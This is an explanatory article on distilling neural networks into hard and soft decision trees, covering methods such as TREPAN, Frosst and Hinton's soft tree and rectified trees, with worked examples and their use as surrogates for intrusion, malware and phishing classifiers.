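# Distilling Neural Networks into Decision Trees, and Their Use in Security Classifiers

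## Neural networks, decision trees and distillation

Distilling a neural network into a decision tree means training the tree on the network's outputs, alone or mixed with the true labels. The network is called the *teacher* and the tree the *student*. Neural networks often classify new cases more accurately than small decision trees, but even their designers have trouble explaining a single decision. A person can follow a small tree as a flowchart. Researchers hope distillation will produce a tree that keeps some of the network's accuracy, or at least describes the network's behaviour.

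Computer security is one field that has adopted the technique. Its classifiers label traffic, programs and messages as harmless or malicious. Analysts who have to act on an alarm want to know what triggered it, and attackers deliberately search for inputs that the classifier mislabels.

### Why a network is hard to read and a tree is easier

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values from the layer below and applies a fixed nonlinear function to that sum. The units between the input and output are called hidden units. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer gives the right class for most training examples.

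Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, trace the difficulty to these hidden units. One can see which inputs activate a unit in the first hidden layer, and how a unit in the last hidden layer affects the output, but in the layers between, both causes and effects are obscure. The effect of one unit also depends on all the others in its layer, so studying it alone reveals little. They add that a deep network reaches reliable decisions by combining a very large number of weak regularities in the training data, and nothing in the network distinguishes real regularities from accidents of the sample. A network may therefore rely on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset for reasons unrelated to the task, and inspecting its weights will not reveal this. Frosst and Hinton conclude that it is wiser to stop trying to explain decisions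 unit by unit, though other researchers have continued to study hidden units since 2017.

A decision tree, by contrast, classifies an input through a series of tests. *Decision Trees*, a page in the documentation of the widely used Python library scikit-learn, shows a tree that separates three species of iris by petal width. A flower with petals of 0.80 cm or less belongs to class 0. Among the others, those up to 1.75 cm belong to class 1 and the rest to class 2. The tests on a flower's path from the first node (the root) to the end point (a leaf) explain its classification. Here there are at most two, and both use petal width, which a botanist can measure. This is a *hard decision tree*, because each input follows exactly one branch at each node it reaches.

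### How a hard tree grows

The standard method is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone published in 1984. It starts with all training examples at the root and tries every feature with every useful threshold. Each candidate divides the examples into those at or below the threshold and those above it. CART then measures how mixed the classes are in each part, commonly by the Gini impurity

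H = Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ),

where pₖ is the share of class k. The score of the split is the average of the two impurities, weighted by the number of examples in each part, and the lowest score wins.

Suppose ten e-mails reach a node, five of them phishing and five legitimate. The impurity H is 0.50. A test on the number of links sends four phishing messages to one group and the remaining six messages to another. The first group is pure (H = 0). The second holds one phishing message and five legitimate ones, so H = 2 × 1/6 × 5/6 ≈ 0.28. The average impurity, weighted by group size, is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.28 ≈ 0.17. If no other test scores lower, CART keeps this one and repeats the search inside each group.

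The procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split available at each step and never revises it. Finding the best possible tree is NP-complete, according to scikit-learn's documentation, so practical algorithms make locally good choices instead. They can miss patterns that only appear when two features are considered together. For example, if the label depends on whether exactly one of two switches is on, testing either switch alone may leave the classes as mixed as before.

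Splits at the lower nodes are less reliable because each extra level doubles the number of examples needed to fill the tree. If 10,000 examples spread evenly, a node ten levels down receives about ten of them, and a threshold chosen on ten examples can easily reflect a coincidence. The tree then overfits, which means it fits its training data but does worse on new data. To limit this, practitioners cap the depth, require a minimum number of examples per leaf, or prune the finished tree. CART's pruning minimises R(T) + α|T|, where R(T) is the tree's error, |T| its number of leaves and α the penalty per leaf. Small changes in the data can also produce a very different tree, which makes it harder to treat the tree as an explanation.

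A teacher can ease a tree's shortage of training examples by labelling as many additional inputs as one can collect or generate. Frosst and Hinton propose using large stores of unlabelled data this way.

The kind of test at each node also affects a tree's size and how easy it is to read. A test on one feature draws a boundary at right angles to that feature's axis. If an attack involves connections that send more bytes than they receive, the true boundary is diagonal, and a tree with single-feature tests has to approximate it with a staircase, adding nodes for every step. A test on a weighted sum of features can draw the diagonal with a single node, using weight +1 on bytes sent and −1 on bytes received. Jordan and Jacobs (1993), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, chose such splits partly because they make the model insensitive to the coordinates used for the data.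 These splits are harder to read, however. Anyone can read "petal width at most 0.80 cm", but a sum over several hundred features needs a picture or careful study.

Jordan and Jacobs also made their splits soft, so an input belongs partly to both sides. Data near a boundary then influence the parameters on both sides, which reduces the harm from dividing the data into ever smaller portions. Frosst and Hinton's *soft decision tree* likewise uses soft splits that depend on all features. Each node computes a weighted sum of the features and turns it into a probability of going left or right.

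### Softmax and soft targets

A classifying network usually ends with one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i and T is a number called the temperature, normally 1.

Suppose a mail filter has the classes phishing, advertising and ordinary mail, and the teacher gives a phishing message the logits 4.5, 2.2 and 0. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The label in the training set is just "phishing", or 1, 0, 0, while in the teacher's distribution advertising is also nine times as probable as ordinary mail. Another phishing message, written to look like a letter from a colleague, might receive 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09. The two messages have the same label but different *soft targets*, the term for a teacher's full distribution when it is used as a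 training label.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argue that these small probabilities carry much of what a teacher has learned about how to generalise. A confident teacher makes them so small that they hardly affect the student's training, so the paper proposes raising the temperature. At T = 2, the probabilities for the message above become 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The classes stay in the same order, but the probabilities of the two wrong ones are now large enough for the student to learn from. The student trains at this higher temperature and returns to T = 1 afterwards. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean also found it useful to add a second training term for the true labels, generally with a much lower weight.

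They tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 test errors and a smaller, unregularised one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another run they removed every 3 from the data used for distillation, so the student could learn about 3s only from the soft targets for other digits. It still recognised 98.6% of the test 3s after they corrected one bias value, which they tuned on the test set.

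The students in these experiments were networks, so the numbers do not apply to trees. A hard tree grown in the usual way also uses only the teacher's most probable class as its label and discards the rest of the distribution. A soft tree learns by gradient descent, as networks do, and can use the whole distribution.

### Accuracy, fidelity and the tree's job

A student model can be judged against the true labels or against its teacher's predictions. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) uses both to evaluate decision trees extracted from neural networks. *Accuracy* is the percentage of test examples that the tree classifies correctly. *Fidelity* is the percentage on which the tree and the network give the same class, whether or not that class is right.

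Fidelity and accuracy can differ widely. Suppose a teacher classifies 60 of 100 connections correctly and a tree agrees with it on 98. The tree's fidelity is 98%, but its accuracy must lie between 58% and 62%, because the two disagree on only two connections. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) reports a smaller gap on a prostate-cancer dataset of 97 samples. A neural network had an F1 score of 0.723 against the true labels, while the hard tree extracted from it had an F1 score of 0.842 against the network's predictions. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of true cases found, and many studies use it to report fidelity.

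High fidelity on one dataset also does not mean that the teacher will work on other data. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) extracted a hard tree with a fidelity of 0.99 from an intrusion detector that was a random forest (a collection of many trees), not a neural network. The detector then recognised none of 1,000 newly generated attacks of a kind it had seemed to identify perfectly.

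Overall fidelity can also overstate how closely a tree imitates its teacher. If a teacher is right 95% of the time, a tree that always gives the true label has a fidelity of 95% but reproduces none of the teacher's errors. For this reason, *NN2Rules* (2022), a method for extracting rules from networks, also reports fidelity on the test cases that the network gets wrong, which matter most to someone debugging a classifier.

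Whether fidelity or accuracy matters more depends on what the tree is for. A *surrogate tree* explains a teacher that stays in use, so fidelity matters most. If the tree is right where the teacher is wrong, it describes the teacher badly. A *replacement tree* takes over the teacher's job, so accuracy, speed and resistance to attack matter more. Frosst and Hinton propose a replacement and accept that it may perform slightly worse than the network. Jacobs and colleagues build surrogates, and consider it generally impractical to replace black-box models with inherently readable ones for network problems. They also acknowledge the standing criticism of surrogates, that after-the-fact explanations may be unreliable or misleading.

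### Security classifiers and their attackers

Intrusion detectors examine network traffic, often through summary features such as the duration of a connection or the size of its packets. Malware classifiers classify programs by their code or by their behaviour when run in isolation. Phishing classifiers examine messages, web addresses and pages. In each case, a miss can let an attack through, while a false alarm wastes an analyst's time or blocks legitimate work.

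Training data are a weak point, at least for network traffic, and their limitations make classifiers more likely to learn shortcuts. Jacobs and colleagues say public datasets are scarce because traffic records raise privacy concerns and companies regard them as proprietary. The available datasets often come from small test networks or synthetic generators. Labelling them takes an expert, because an attack in a packet trace is much harder to recognise than a cat in a photograph.

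Security classifiers also face *evasion attacks*, in which an attacker changes an input so that the classifier mislabels it, for example by padding a malicious program with harmless code or by slowing down an attack until its timing resembles normal use. The changed input must still do what the attacker intends, so a modified virus must still run.

How hard it is to evade a classifier depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker with full access to the model can calculate which changes to an input will alter the output. For a hard tree, this may only require reading the thresholds along one path. An attacker limited to queries submits inputs and observes the answers, which may be labels alone or may include probabilities. An attacker with no access can still train a similar classifier on other data and hope that inputs that fool the copy also fool the original. An *adaptive attacker* knows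 which defence is in place and designs the attack against it, so a defence tested only against older, fixed attacks has faced an easier test.

Many distillation methods need only query access to the model. An outsider who can query a detector enough times can therefore train a tree on its outputs, just as its owner can.

### From TREPAN to the soft tree

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik presented in 1996, queries the network as an oracle that returns a class for any input. It relabels the training data with the network's answers and then grows a hard tree. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each split. When too few training examples reach a node, TREPAN generates more by drawing each feature's value at random from that feature's distribution in the training data, within the limits set by the tests higher up the path. It first expands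 the node with the largest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), which favors nodes that many inputs reach and where the tree often disagrees with the network. Its tests take the form "at least m of these n conditions hold", a compromise between a single threshold and a weighted sum.

Craven and Shavlik compared the result with C4.5, a tree learner similar to CART, trained directly on the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
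|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees beat C4.5 on all four tasks, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They were also small. TREPAN was limited to 15 inner nodes, and on the protein task it needed 10 nodes on average, compared with 155 for C4.5. But the networks had at most 40 hidden units, and Craven and Shavlik measured comprehensibility by counting nodes and symbols, without asking anyone to read the trees. Because TREPAN draws each feature separately, it can produce combinations that never occur in reality, so some splits may describe the network's behaviour on impossible inputs. According to *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022), later variants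 used other heuristics to generate examples, replaced sharp tests with fuzzy ones, or kept TREPAN's sampling and grew an ordinary CART tree from it.

Soft trees have a separate origin. In 1994 Jordan and Jacobs published the journal version of their hierarchical mixture of experts, a tree with soft splits and a small linear model at each leaf, trained on data without a teacher. In 2006 Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil showed with "model compression" that a single small model could imitate a large ensemble, and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean built on that work when they introduced distillation with a temperature in 2015. Frosst and Hinton combined the two approaches in 2017. They simplified the mixture of experts by giving each leaf a fixed distribution over classes, and trained the tree on a neural network's soft targets. Work on extracting hard trees also continued. *Extracting PAC Decision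 Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) still treats the classifier as an oracle, but also calculates how many examples and nodes are enough for the tree to approximately match it with high probability.

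## How a soft decision tree is trained to mimic a network

CART fixes one split at a time, whereas Frosst and Hinton choose the depth first, build the full tree, and then train all its parameters together by gradient descent. A tree with d levels of inner nodes has 2ᵈ − 1 inner nodes and 2ᵈ leaves, so eight levels give 255 inner nodes and 256 leaves.

Gradient descent can train a soft decision tree because the branch probabilities change smoothly with the weights, and so does the loss, a number that measures how badly the tree fits its targets. With hard thresholds, moving a threshold slightly usually leaves every example on the same branch, so the loss doesn't change and gradient descent can't use it to adjust the threshold.

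### Filters, branches and leaves

Each inner node i has a *filter* wᵢ, which holds one weight per input feature, and a single number bᵢ, the bias. The node sends an input x to the right with probability

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)),

and to the left with probability 1 − pᵢ(x). The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Take a node with weight +1 on kilobytes sent, −1 on kilobytes received and a bias of 0. With β = 1, a connection that sends 2 kB more than it receives goes right with probability 0.88. If it sends only 0.5 kB more, the probability is 0.62.

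Frosst and Hinton added the factor β, an inverse temperature, to avoid very soft decisions. It is unrelated to the temperature that softens a teacher's outputs. At β = 10, the second connection goes right with probability 0.99. Multiplying the weights and bias by ten would have the same effect, so β changes the course of training without enlarging the set of trees that training can reach. With a larger β, the same small step in a weight moves the probability further. The paper gives no value for β.

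Each leaf ℓ has a fixed distribution over the classes, the softmax of a few learned numbers φ:

Qₗₖ = exp(φₗₖ) / Σⱼ exp(φₗⱼ).

Frosst and Hinton call their model a "hierarchical mixture of bigots", a play on Jordan and Jacobs's mixture of experts, because each leaf produces the same output for every input that reaches it. Nearly all the parameters are in the filters. For MNIST images of 784 pixels, a tree with eight levels of inner nodes has 202,735 parameters, with 255 × 785 in its filters and biases and 256 × 10 in its leaves.

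### From branch probabilities to a class

The *path probability* of a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities on the way to it. For example, a tree might have two levels of inner nodes and two classes, A and B. The root might send an input right with probability 0.8, its left child with probability 0.3, and its right child with probability 0.6.

| Leaf | Path | Path probability | Class A | Class B |
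|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, left | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | left, right | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | right, left | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | right, right | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The tree can use these probabilities to choose a class in two ways. Averaging the leaves by path probability gives A a probability of 0.14 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.2 + 0.32 × 0.6 + 0.48 × 0.4 = 0.522, so the tree chooses A. Using only the most probable leaf, leaf 4, gives B. Frosst and Hinton found the average slightly more accurate on test data, but it depends on every filter in the tree. They therefore use the most probable leaf, whose explanation involves only the filters along one path. In this example, that explanation omits the other leaves, which together hold more than half of the probability.

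A larger β brings the two methods' answers closer. If β doubles, the three branch probabilities become 0.94, 0.16 and 0.69, leaf 4 receives 0.65 of the probability, and the average gives A a probability of only 0.48, so both methods choose B.

Taking the likelier branch at every node also does not always lead to the most probable leaf. Suppose the root goes right with probability 0.6 and the right child splits evenly, so each of its two leaves has probability 0.30. If the left child sends 90% of its 0.4 to one leaf, that leaf has probability 0.36 and is the most probable, even though it lies on the root's less likely side.

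### The targets

For every training input the teacher supplies a distribution over the classes, and Frosst and Hinton combine it with the true label. If a is the weight of the true label, the target for class k is

tₖ = a·yₖ + (1 − a)·qₖ,

where yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and qₖ is the teacher's probability. Suppose the true class is A, the teacher gives A 0.6 and B 0.4, and a is 0.25. The target is then 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. For an unlabelled input there is no yₖ, and the teacher's distribution serves as the whole target. Frosst and Hinton report neither the weight they used nor a temperature for the teacher, so anyone repeating the experiment has to search for both.

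Training on this mixture of the true label and the teacher's output is equivalent to adding two losses, a true-label loss with weight a and a teacher loss with weight 1 − a, because cross-entropy is linear in the target. The usual method for training a student network keeps the two losses separate because it raises the temperature of both teacher and student only in the teacher loss. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes the convention of multiplying the teacher loss by the square of the temperature (16 at a temperature of 4), which keeps its gradients comparable in size to those of the true-label loss. Fitting an ordinary tree to the teacher's softened outputs is different, because the tree would learn the softened probabilities themselves and be less confident than its teacher.

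### The loss, and an error in the printed equation

Frosst and Hinton describe the loss in words as the cross-entropy between each leaf and the target, weighted by the leaf's path probability. Their equation 3, with t for the target, reads

L(x) = −log( Σₗ Pₗ(x) Σₖ tₖ log Qₗₖ ).

This formula cannot be right, because the sum inside the large brackets is negative and so has no real logarithm. Each Qₗₖ comes from a softmax and lies strictly between 0 and 1, so its logarithm is negative. The targets and the path probabilities that multiply these logarithms are never negative, and each set sums to 1, so the total is negative too.

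The version in words is easy to write down. The cross-entropy of leaf ℓ is −Σₖ tₖ log Qₗₖ. Weighting each leaf by Pₗ(x) and adding gives

L(x) = −Σₗ Pₗ(x) Σₖ tₖ log Qₗₖ,

which is the printed equation without its outer logarithm. For the example tree and a target of 0.7 and 0.3, the cross-entropies of the four leaves are 0.765, 1.194, 0.632 and 0.795 (with natural logarithms). The loss is 0.14 × 0.765 + 0.06 × 1.194 + 0.32 × 0.632 + 0.48 × 0.795 = 0.762. The printed formula would ask for the logarithm of −0.762.

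There are other possible repairs. One averages the leaves first and then takes the cross-entropy of the average:

L(x) = −Σₖ tₖ log( Σₗ Pₗ(x) Qₗₖ ).

In the example, the loss of the average is −0.7 log 0.522 − 0.3 log 0.478 = 0.677. It never exceeds the leaf-by-leaf loss, because the negative logarithm is convex. Neither loss can fall below 0.611, the entropy of the target. The printed equation may instead be missing an exponential. With one added, it becomes −log Σₗ Pₗ(x) exp(Σₖ tₖ log Qₗₖ), which keeps the outer logarithm, is well defined and gives 0.755 here. When the label is a single class, this version equals the loss of the average. Only the first repair matches the paper's prose.

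The choice of loss affects what the tree learns. If the leaves are held fixed, the leaf-by-leaf loss is lowest when all of an input's probability goes to the leaf closest to its target, which in the example is leaf 3, with a loss of 0.632. The loss of the average can be lower when the tree mixes leaves. Putting one third of the probability on leaf 1 and two thirds on leaf 3 gives A exactly 0.7 and reaches the minimum loss of 0.611, although no single leaf predicts 0.7. The leaf-by-leaf loss therefore suits a tree that takes its answer from one leaf, while the loss of the average suits a tree that averages its leaves.

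Public implementations do not show which loss Frosst and Hinton used. *distill nn tree*, a TensorFlow implementation, is described in its README as following the paper in all details. But it can train a tree, so it must depart from equation 3, which would be undefined from the first batch. The developer xuyxu warns that the training loss in *Soft Decision Tree*, a PyTorch implementation, can suddenly become undefined. Its loss is therefore defined at first, so this code must also compute something other than equation 3. Neither README gives the formula.

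Later soft trees use variants of the averaged loss. Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, define the tree's prediction as the average over leaves and train it with cross-entropy, but their network implementation averages the leaves' logits rather than their probabilities. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and target distributions. This divergence is the cross-entropy minus the target's entropy, which in the example is 0.677 − 0.611 = 0.066. The target does not depend on the tree, so subtracting its entropy leaves the gradients unchanged.

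### What one training step changes

The gradients of the leaf-by-leaf loss show how the parts of the tree learn. For a leaf,

∂L/∂φₗₖ = Pₗ(x)(Qₗₖ − tₖ).

Each training step moves every leaf's distribution towards the target, in proportion to the probability that the input reaches that leaf. In the example, leaf 4 gives A a probability of 0.4 and the target is 0.7, so the step raises A there, eight times as strongly as it would at leaf 2 for an equal error. If the filters are fixed, the best distribution for a leaf is the average of the targets across the whole training set, weighted by each input's probability of reaching that leaf. This is like the class shares in a CART leaf, except that every input counts at least a little in every leaf.

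For an inner node with weighted sum zᵢ, the gradient is

∂L/∂zᵢ = β Pᵢ(x) pᵢ(x)(1 − pᵢ(x)) (Rᵢ − Lᵢ),

where Pᵢ(x) is the probability of reaching the node, and Rᵢ and Lᵢ are the expected losses if the input goes right or left from there. At the right child of the example tree, going right costs 0.795 and going left 0.632. With β = 1 the gradient is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.163 ≈ 0.031. It is positive, so the step lowers the weighted sum and sends the input further left, towards leaf 3. If that continues, leaf 3 overtakes leaf 4 and the tree's answer changes from B to A. Other inputs pull on the same filter at the same time, and the filter settles where these pulls balance.

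This formula also shows the method's main weakness, which is that a node learns slowly when its split is lopsided. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 when a node divides an input evenly but 0.001 when it sends 99.9% to one side, so the node then learns about 250 times more slowly. The subtree on the other side hardly learns either, because its leaves receive almost no path probability.

### Keeping both branches in use

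Frosst and Hinton ran into exactly this problem. Without a correction, training tended to get stuck with one or more nodes sending almost everything to a single subtree. They added a penalty on uneven use. For each inner node they compute the average share of inputs that goes right, counting each input by its probability of reaching the node:

αᵢ = Σₓ Pᵢ(x) pᵢ(x) / Σₓ Pᵢ(x).

Suppose one input reaches a node with probability 0.8 and goes right with probability 0.6, while another reaches it with probability 0.1 and goes right with probability 0.1. Weighting each input by its probability of reaching the node gives αᵢ = (0.48 + 0.01)/0.9 ≈ 0.54. A plain average would give 0.35 because it counts both inputs equally, even though the second rarely reaches the node.

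The penalty is the cross-entropy between an even division and the actual one, summed over the inner nodes:

C = −λ Σᵢ [0.5 log αᵢ + 0.5 log(1 − αᵢ)].

Ignoring λ, a node adds 0.69 to the penalty when α is 0.5, 0.92 when it is 0.8 and 2.31 when it is 0.99. The penalty applies to the average over many inputs, so it does not discourage firm decisions about individual ones. A node that sends half of its inputs right with probability 0.99 and the other half left with probability 0.99 has an α of 0.5 and receives the minimum penalty.

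The penalty can free a stuck node because its gradient does not vanish when the gradient of the classification loss does. If a node sends every input right with the same probability p, the penalty's gradient with respect to the weighted sum is λβ(p − 0.5). As p approaches 1, this gradient approaches λβ/2, while the gradient of the classification loss approaches zero.

An even split makes less sense lower in the tree. A node just above the leaves may handle only two classes, one much more common than the other, and an even split would send some of the common class to the same side as the rare one. Frosst and Hinton obtained better test accuracy when they made the penalty's strength proportional to 2⁻ᵈ, where d is the node's depth. If the root has depth 0, a node three levels down has one eighth of the root's penalty strength. A full tree has 2ᵈ nodes at depth d, so the penalty strengths at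 each level add up to the same total.

Estimating α is also harder deeper in the tree. Training uses small batches, and the expected number of examples at a node halves with each level. With a batch of 128, a node at depth 7 receives the equivalent of one example, and an α computed from one example is mostly noise. Frosst and Hinton therefore keep a running average over earlier batches that gives values less weight as they age. The time window grows exponentially with depth, so deep nodes use many more batches than the root. They report much better test accuracy with both the decaying penalty and the growing window.

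The running average has practical side effects. According to the README of *distill nn tree*, training depends on the batch size, and an incomplete batch at the end of an epoch causes an error. The project used batches of four with a tree of depth 4, so a node at the lowest level receives on average only half an example per batch, which makes the running average indispensable.

xuyxu sets λ to 0.001 by default and blames the undefined losses on the sigmoid's tiny gradients, recommending a smaller learning rate. Tiny gradients by themselves would only slow training down. The penalty offers a more direct route to the failure: once a computer rounds α to exactly 1, log(1 − α) is minus infinity. Keeping α slightly away from 0 and 1 in the code would prevent that, whatever the learning rate.

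### Recent changes to the training

A soft tree trained this way still spreads each input over many leaves, and each filter still uses every feature. Moayyedi and Yang address both problems in work on bridge maintenance. They "freeze" a trained soft tree by replacing each sigmoid with a hard test of whether the weighted sum exceeds zero, and each leaf distribution with its most likely class. This produces a hard decision tree whose tests still use weighted sums.

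Freezing loses accuracy if many branch probabilities are far from 0 and 1. Moayyedi and Yang therefore lowered the sigmoid's temperature, 1/β, during training. They tested this on 10,000 synthetic points with two features and four classes, using trees with 63 inner nodes.

| Sigmoid temperature in training | Accuracy of soft tree | Accuracy after freezing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 100 | 46.90% | 27.05% |
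| Fixed at 1 | 90.35% | 83.10% |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 77.55% | 76.05% |
| Lowered from 100 to 0.01 | 80.70% | 80.65% |
| Lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 91.85% | 91.80% |

Starting the temperature at 0.01 makes the sigmoid almost a step, so gradient descent works poorly. Starting at 1 and cooling slowly gives usable gradients early on and nearly hard decisions at the end, so freezing those decisions loses almost no accuracy. Starting at 100 with the same cooling schedule lowers the final accuracy by 11 points. These results come from one small dataset, and images or network traffic with hundreds of features may need a different schedule.

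To shorten the tests, Moayyedi and Yang add a penalty on the absolute values of all filter weights, which pushes many of them towards zero. After freezing, they remove nodes whose weights have almost vanished, since such a node sends every input the same way. They then use linear programming to find paths that no input can follow, for instance because one node requires x₁ + x₂ > 5 and a later one requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Finally, they merge neighbouring leaves that predict the same class. Even when they removed almost no nodes for having small weights, the check for impossible paths removed a substantial number, so a tree of fixed depth can evidently contain many nodes that do nothing. The strongest weight penalty they tried, 0.01, lowered accuracy.

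*Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) limits the number of leaves each input reaches, instead of cooling the sigmoid. Each input first goes to its k best leaves, for example four, and k is reduced during training. Starting with k = 1 fails because the gradient then carries no information about the other leaves. In the last phase, k is 1 and only the models at the leaves continue to learn. For part of that phase, each leaf also trains on inputs for which it is the second-best leaf. These inputs lie just across the leaf's boundary, and including them reduces overfitting.

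The heat-pump work grows the tree from the root instead of fixing its depth, and deepens only the leaves whose output still differs significantly from the target distribution. The tree therefore stays shallow in regions where a single leaf matches the target and has more nodes where the target is more complicated.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) shows that gradient descent can also train hard trees with single-feature tests. The method uses a straight-through operator, so each node makes a hard decision when the tree computes its output, but the algorithm treats that decision as smooth when it computes the gradients. Training optimises all splits jointly, as in a soft tree, and the finished model is already hard, so it needs no freezing.

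Shamir (2025), in *Soft Decision Tree classifier*, implemented Frosst and Hinton's tree in PyTorch and built a variant in which each node also receives the outputs of its parent and grandparent. The extra inputs did not raise the average AUC, which was 0.87 for both versions across seven clinical datasets. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Training took 30 to 60 seconds on a graphics processor, while the other methods tested, including ordinary trees and random forests, took a few seconds at most.

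Shamir trained on true labels without a teacher, as did Moayyedi and Yang in their synthetic test. Both methods could use a teacher's distribution in place of the label in the loss, but neither work tests how well that would perform.

### Growing a hard tree on soft labels

A hard decision tree can also learn from soft targets. *Rectified Decision Trees* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) changes CART just enough for it to accept them. Each split still tests a single feature, and training needs no gradients. Li and colleagues intend the tree to replace its teacher, which can be a neural network, a forest or any other classifier that outputs probabilities.

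Training a rectified tree starts by mixing the true label and the teacher's distribution with a weight a, as in the formula for tₖ above. CART calculates a node's impurity from its class shares pₖ. In a rectified tree, pₖ is the average of the mixed labels for class k over the examples in the node, and the search for the best split is otherwise unchanged.

Suppose a node holds four e-mails. The first two are phishing and the last two legitimate, and the teacher gives them phishing probabilities of 0.95, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.05. One test separates the first e-mail from the other three, and another separates the second. With hard labels, both tests have a weighted Gini impurity of 0.33, because each leaves one phishing and two legitimate e-mails together. With the teacher's probabilities (a = 0), the impurity is 0.37 for the first test and 0.49 for the second. The rectified tree therefore chooses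 the first test, which separates the e-mail that the teacher gave a probability of 0.95, while CART would have to break the tie arbitrarily.

Li and colleagues argue, in essence, that soft labels help because hard labels allow a node with N examples and K classes only (N + K − 1)! / ((K − 1)! N!) different combinations of class counts. Five examples and two classes give six combinations, with only three different values of Gini impurity. Soft labels remove this coarseness, which matters most in small nodes near the bottom of the tree. With Gini impurity, the split search is also equivalent to fitting an ordinary regression tree to the mixed label vectors by squared error, because the two scores differ only by a constant for any given node. Standard regression-tree software can therefore do most of the training.

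The stopping rule also has to change, because CART stops when all examples in a node have the same label, and soft labels are almost never identical. A rectified tree stops when all examples in a node have the same most probable class, or when the node has no more than a minimum number of examples, five in the experiments. Two messages with phishing probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 can therefore end up in one leaf, which predicts the average of their mixed labels. The rule may also help explain why most rectified trees came out smaller than ordinary ones. If the teacher's prediction is confident enough to outweigh a mistaken label, the tree does not need extra nodes to isolate that example.

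The soft label for each example has to come from a teacher that was not trained on that example. A model often gives nearly 100% probability to the correct class of an example it was trained on, and such a soft label contains little more information than the hard one. In *Rectified Decision Trees* (2019), the earlier version of the work, Bai, Li and colleagues divide the training set into five parts, train a teacher on four of them and use it to label the fifth, until every part has been labelled this way. They do this five times, with a new division each time, and average the labels for each example, which takes 25 teachers in total.

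*Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) takes the same precaution when distilling into ensembles of boosted trees rather than single trees. Its teachers take labelled examples as part of their input, so an answer could leak directly into a soft label. Li and colleagues used the repeated division only for forest teachers. For neural networks, they trained one teacher and softened its outputs with a temperature of 4.

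The weight on the true labels, a, was chosen by trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. When the teacher was a forest, 0.2 worked reasonably well on all datasets, but the best value rose with the number of classes. It was 0.9 for a task with 26 letters, so the tree learned almost entirely from the true labels.

### Growing a hard tree on new inputs

Soft labels give a tree more information about each training example, but they do not add examples. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) instead generate as many inputs as the tree needs, and their teacher supplies only a class for each one. The resulting surrogate tree is used to find faults in the teacher, which may be a neural network or a random forest. TRUSTEE, the tool Jacobs and colleagues used for their audits, also grows hard surrogate trees on a teacher's labels.

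Bastani and colleagues first model what inputs look like by fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training inputs. Features are independent within each component, but the mixture as a whole can represent some dependence between them. For example, if large packets usually occur in long connections, one component can cover large packets in long connections and another can cover small packets in short ones. TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it would pair packet sizes with connection lengths regardless of this pattern.

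The algorithm then grows the tree from the root, and at every node it draws fresh inputs that satisfy all tests on the path so far. With single-feature tests, those conditions reduce to a lower and an upper limit for each feature, and sampling takes three steps:

1. Multiply the weight of each component by the probability that it produces an input within the limits, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
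2. Pick a component at random according to the new weights.
3. Draw each feature from that component's Gaussian, cut off at the limits.

For example, a single feature might have two equally weighted components with means 0 and 4 and standard deviation 1. At a node that requires values above 2, a draw from the first component qualifies with probability 0.023 and a draw from the second with probability 0.977. These probabilities are also the components' new weights, so nearly all new inputs come from the second component. The teacher labels the inputs, and the algorithm chooses the split with the best score, as CART does. A node ten levels down can have as many examples as the root, which avoids the shortage of examples that makes deep splits unreliable.

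Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples per node grows, the tree converges to the one CART's greedy procedure would build if it had the teacher's answers over the whole input distribution. The proof assumes that this ideal tree is well defined and that the density of the inputs is bounded, continuous and zero outside a bounded region. Two formulas contain misprints. The theorem bounds the probability that the two trees agree, which should be the probability that they disagree. The Gini formula omits the squares on the class probabilities, so as printed it would always equal zero.

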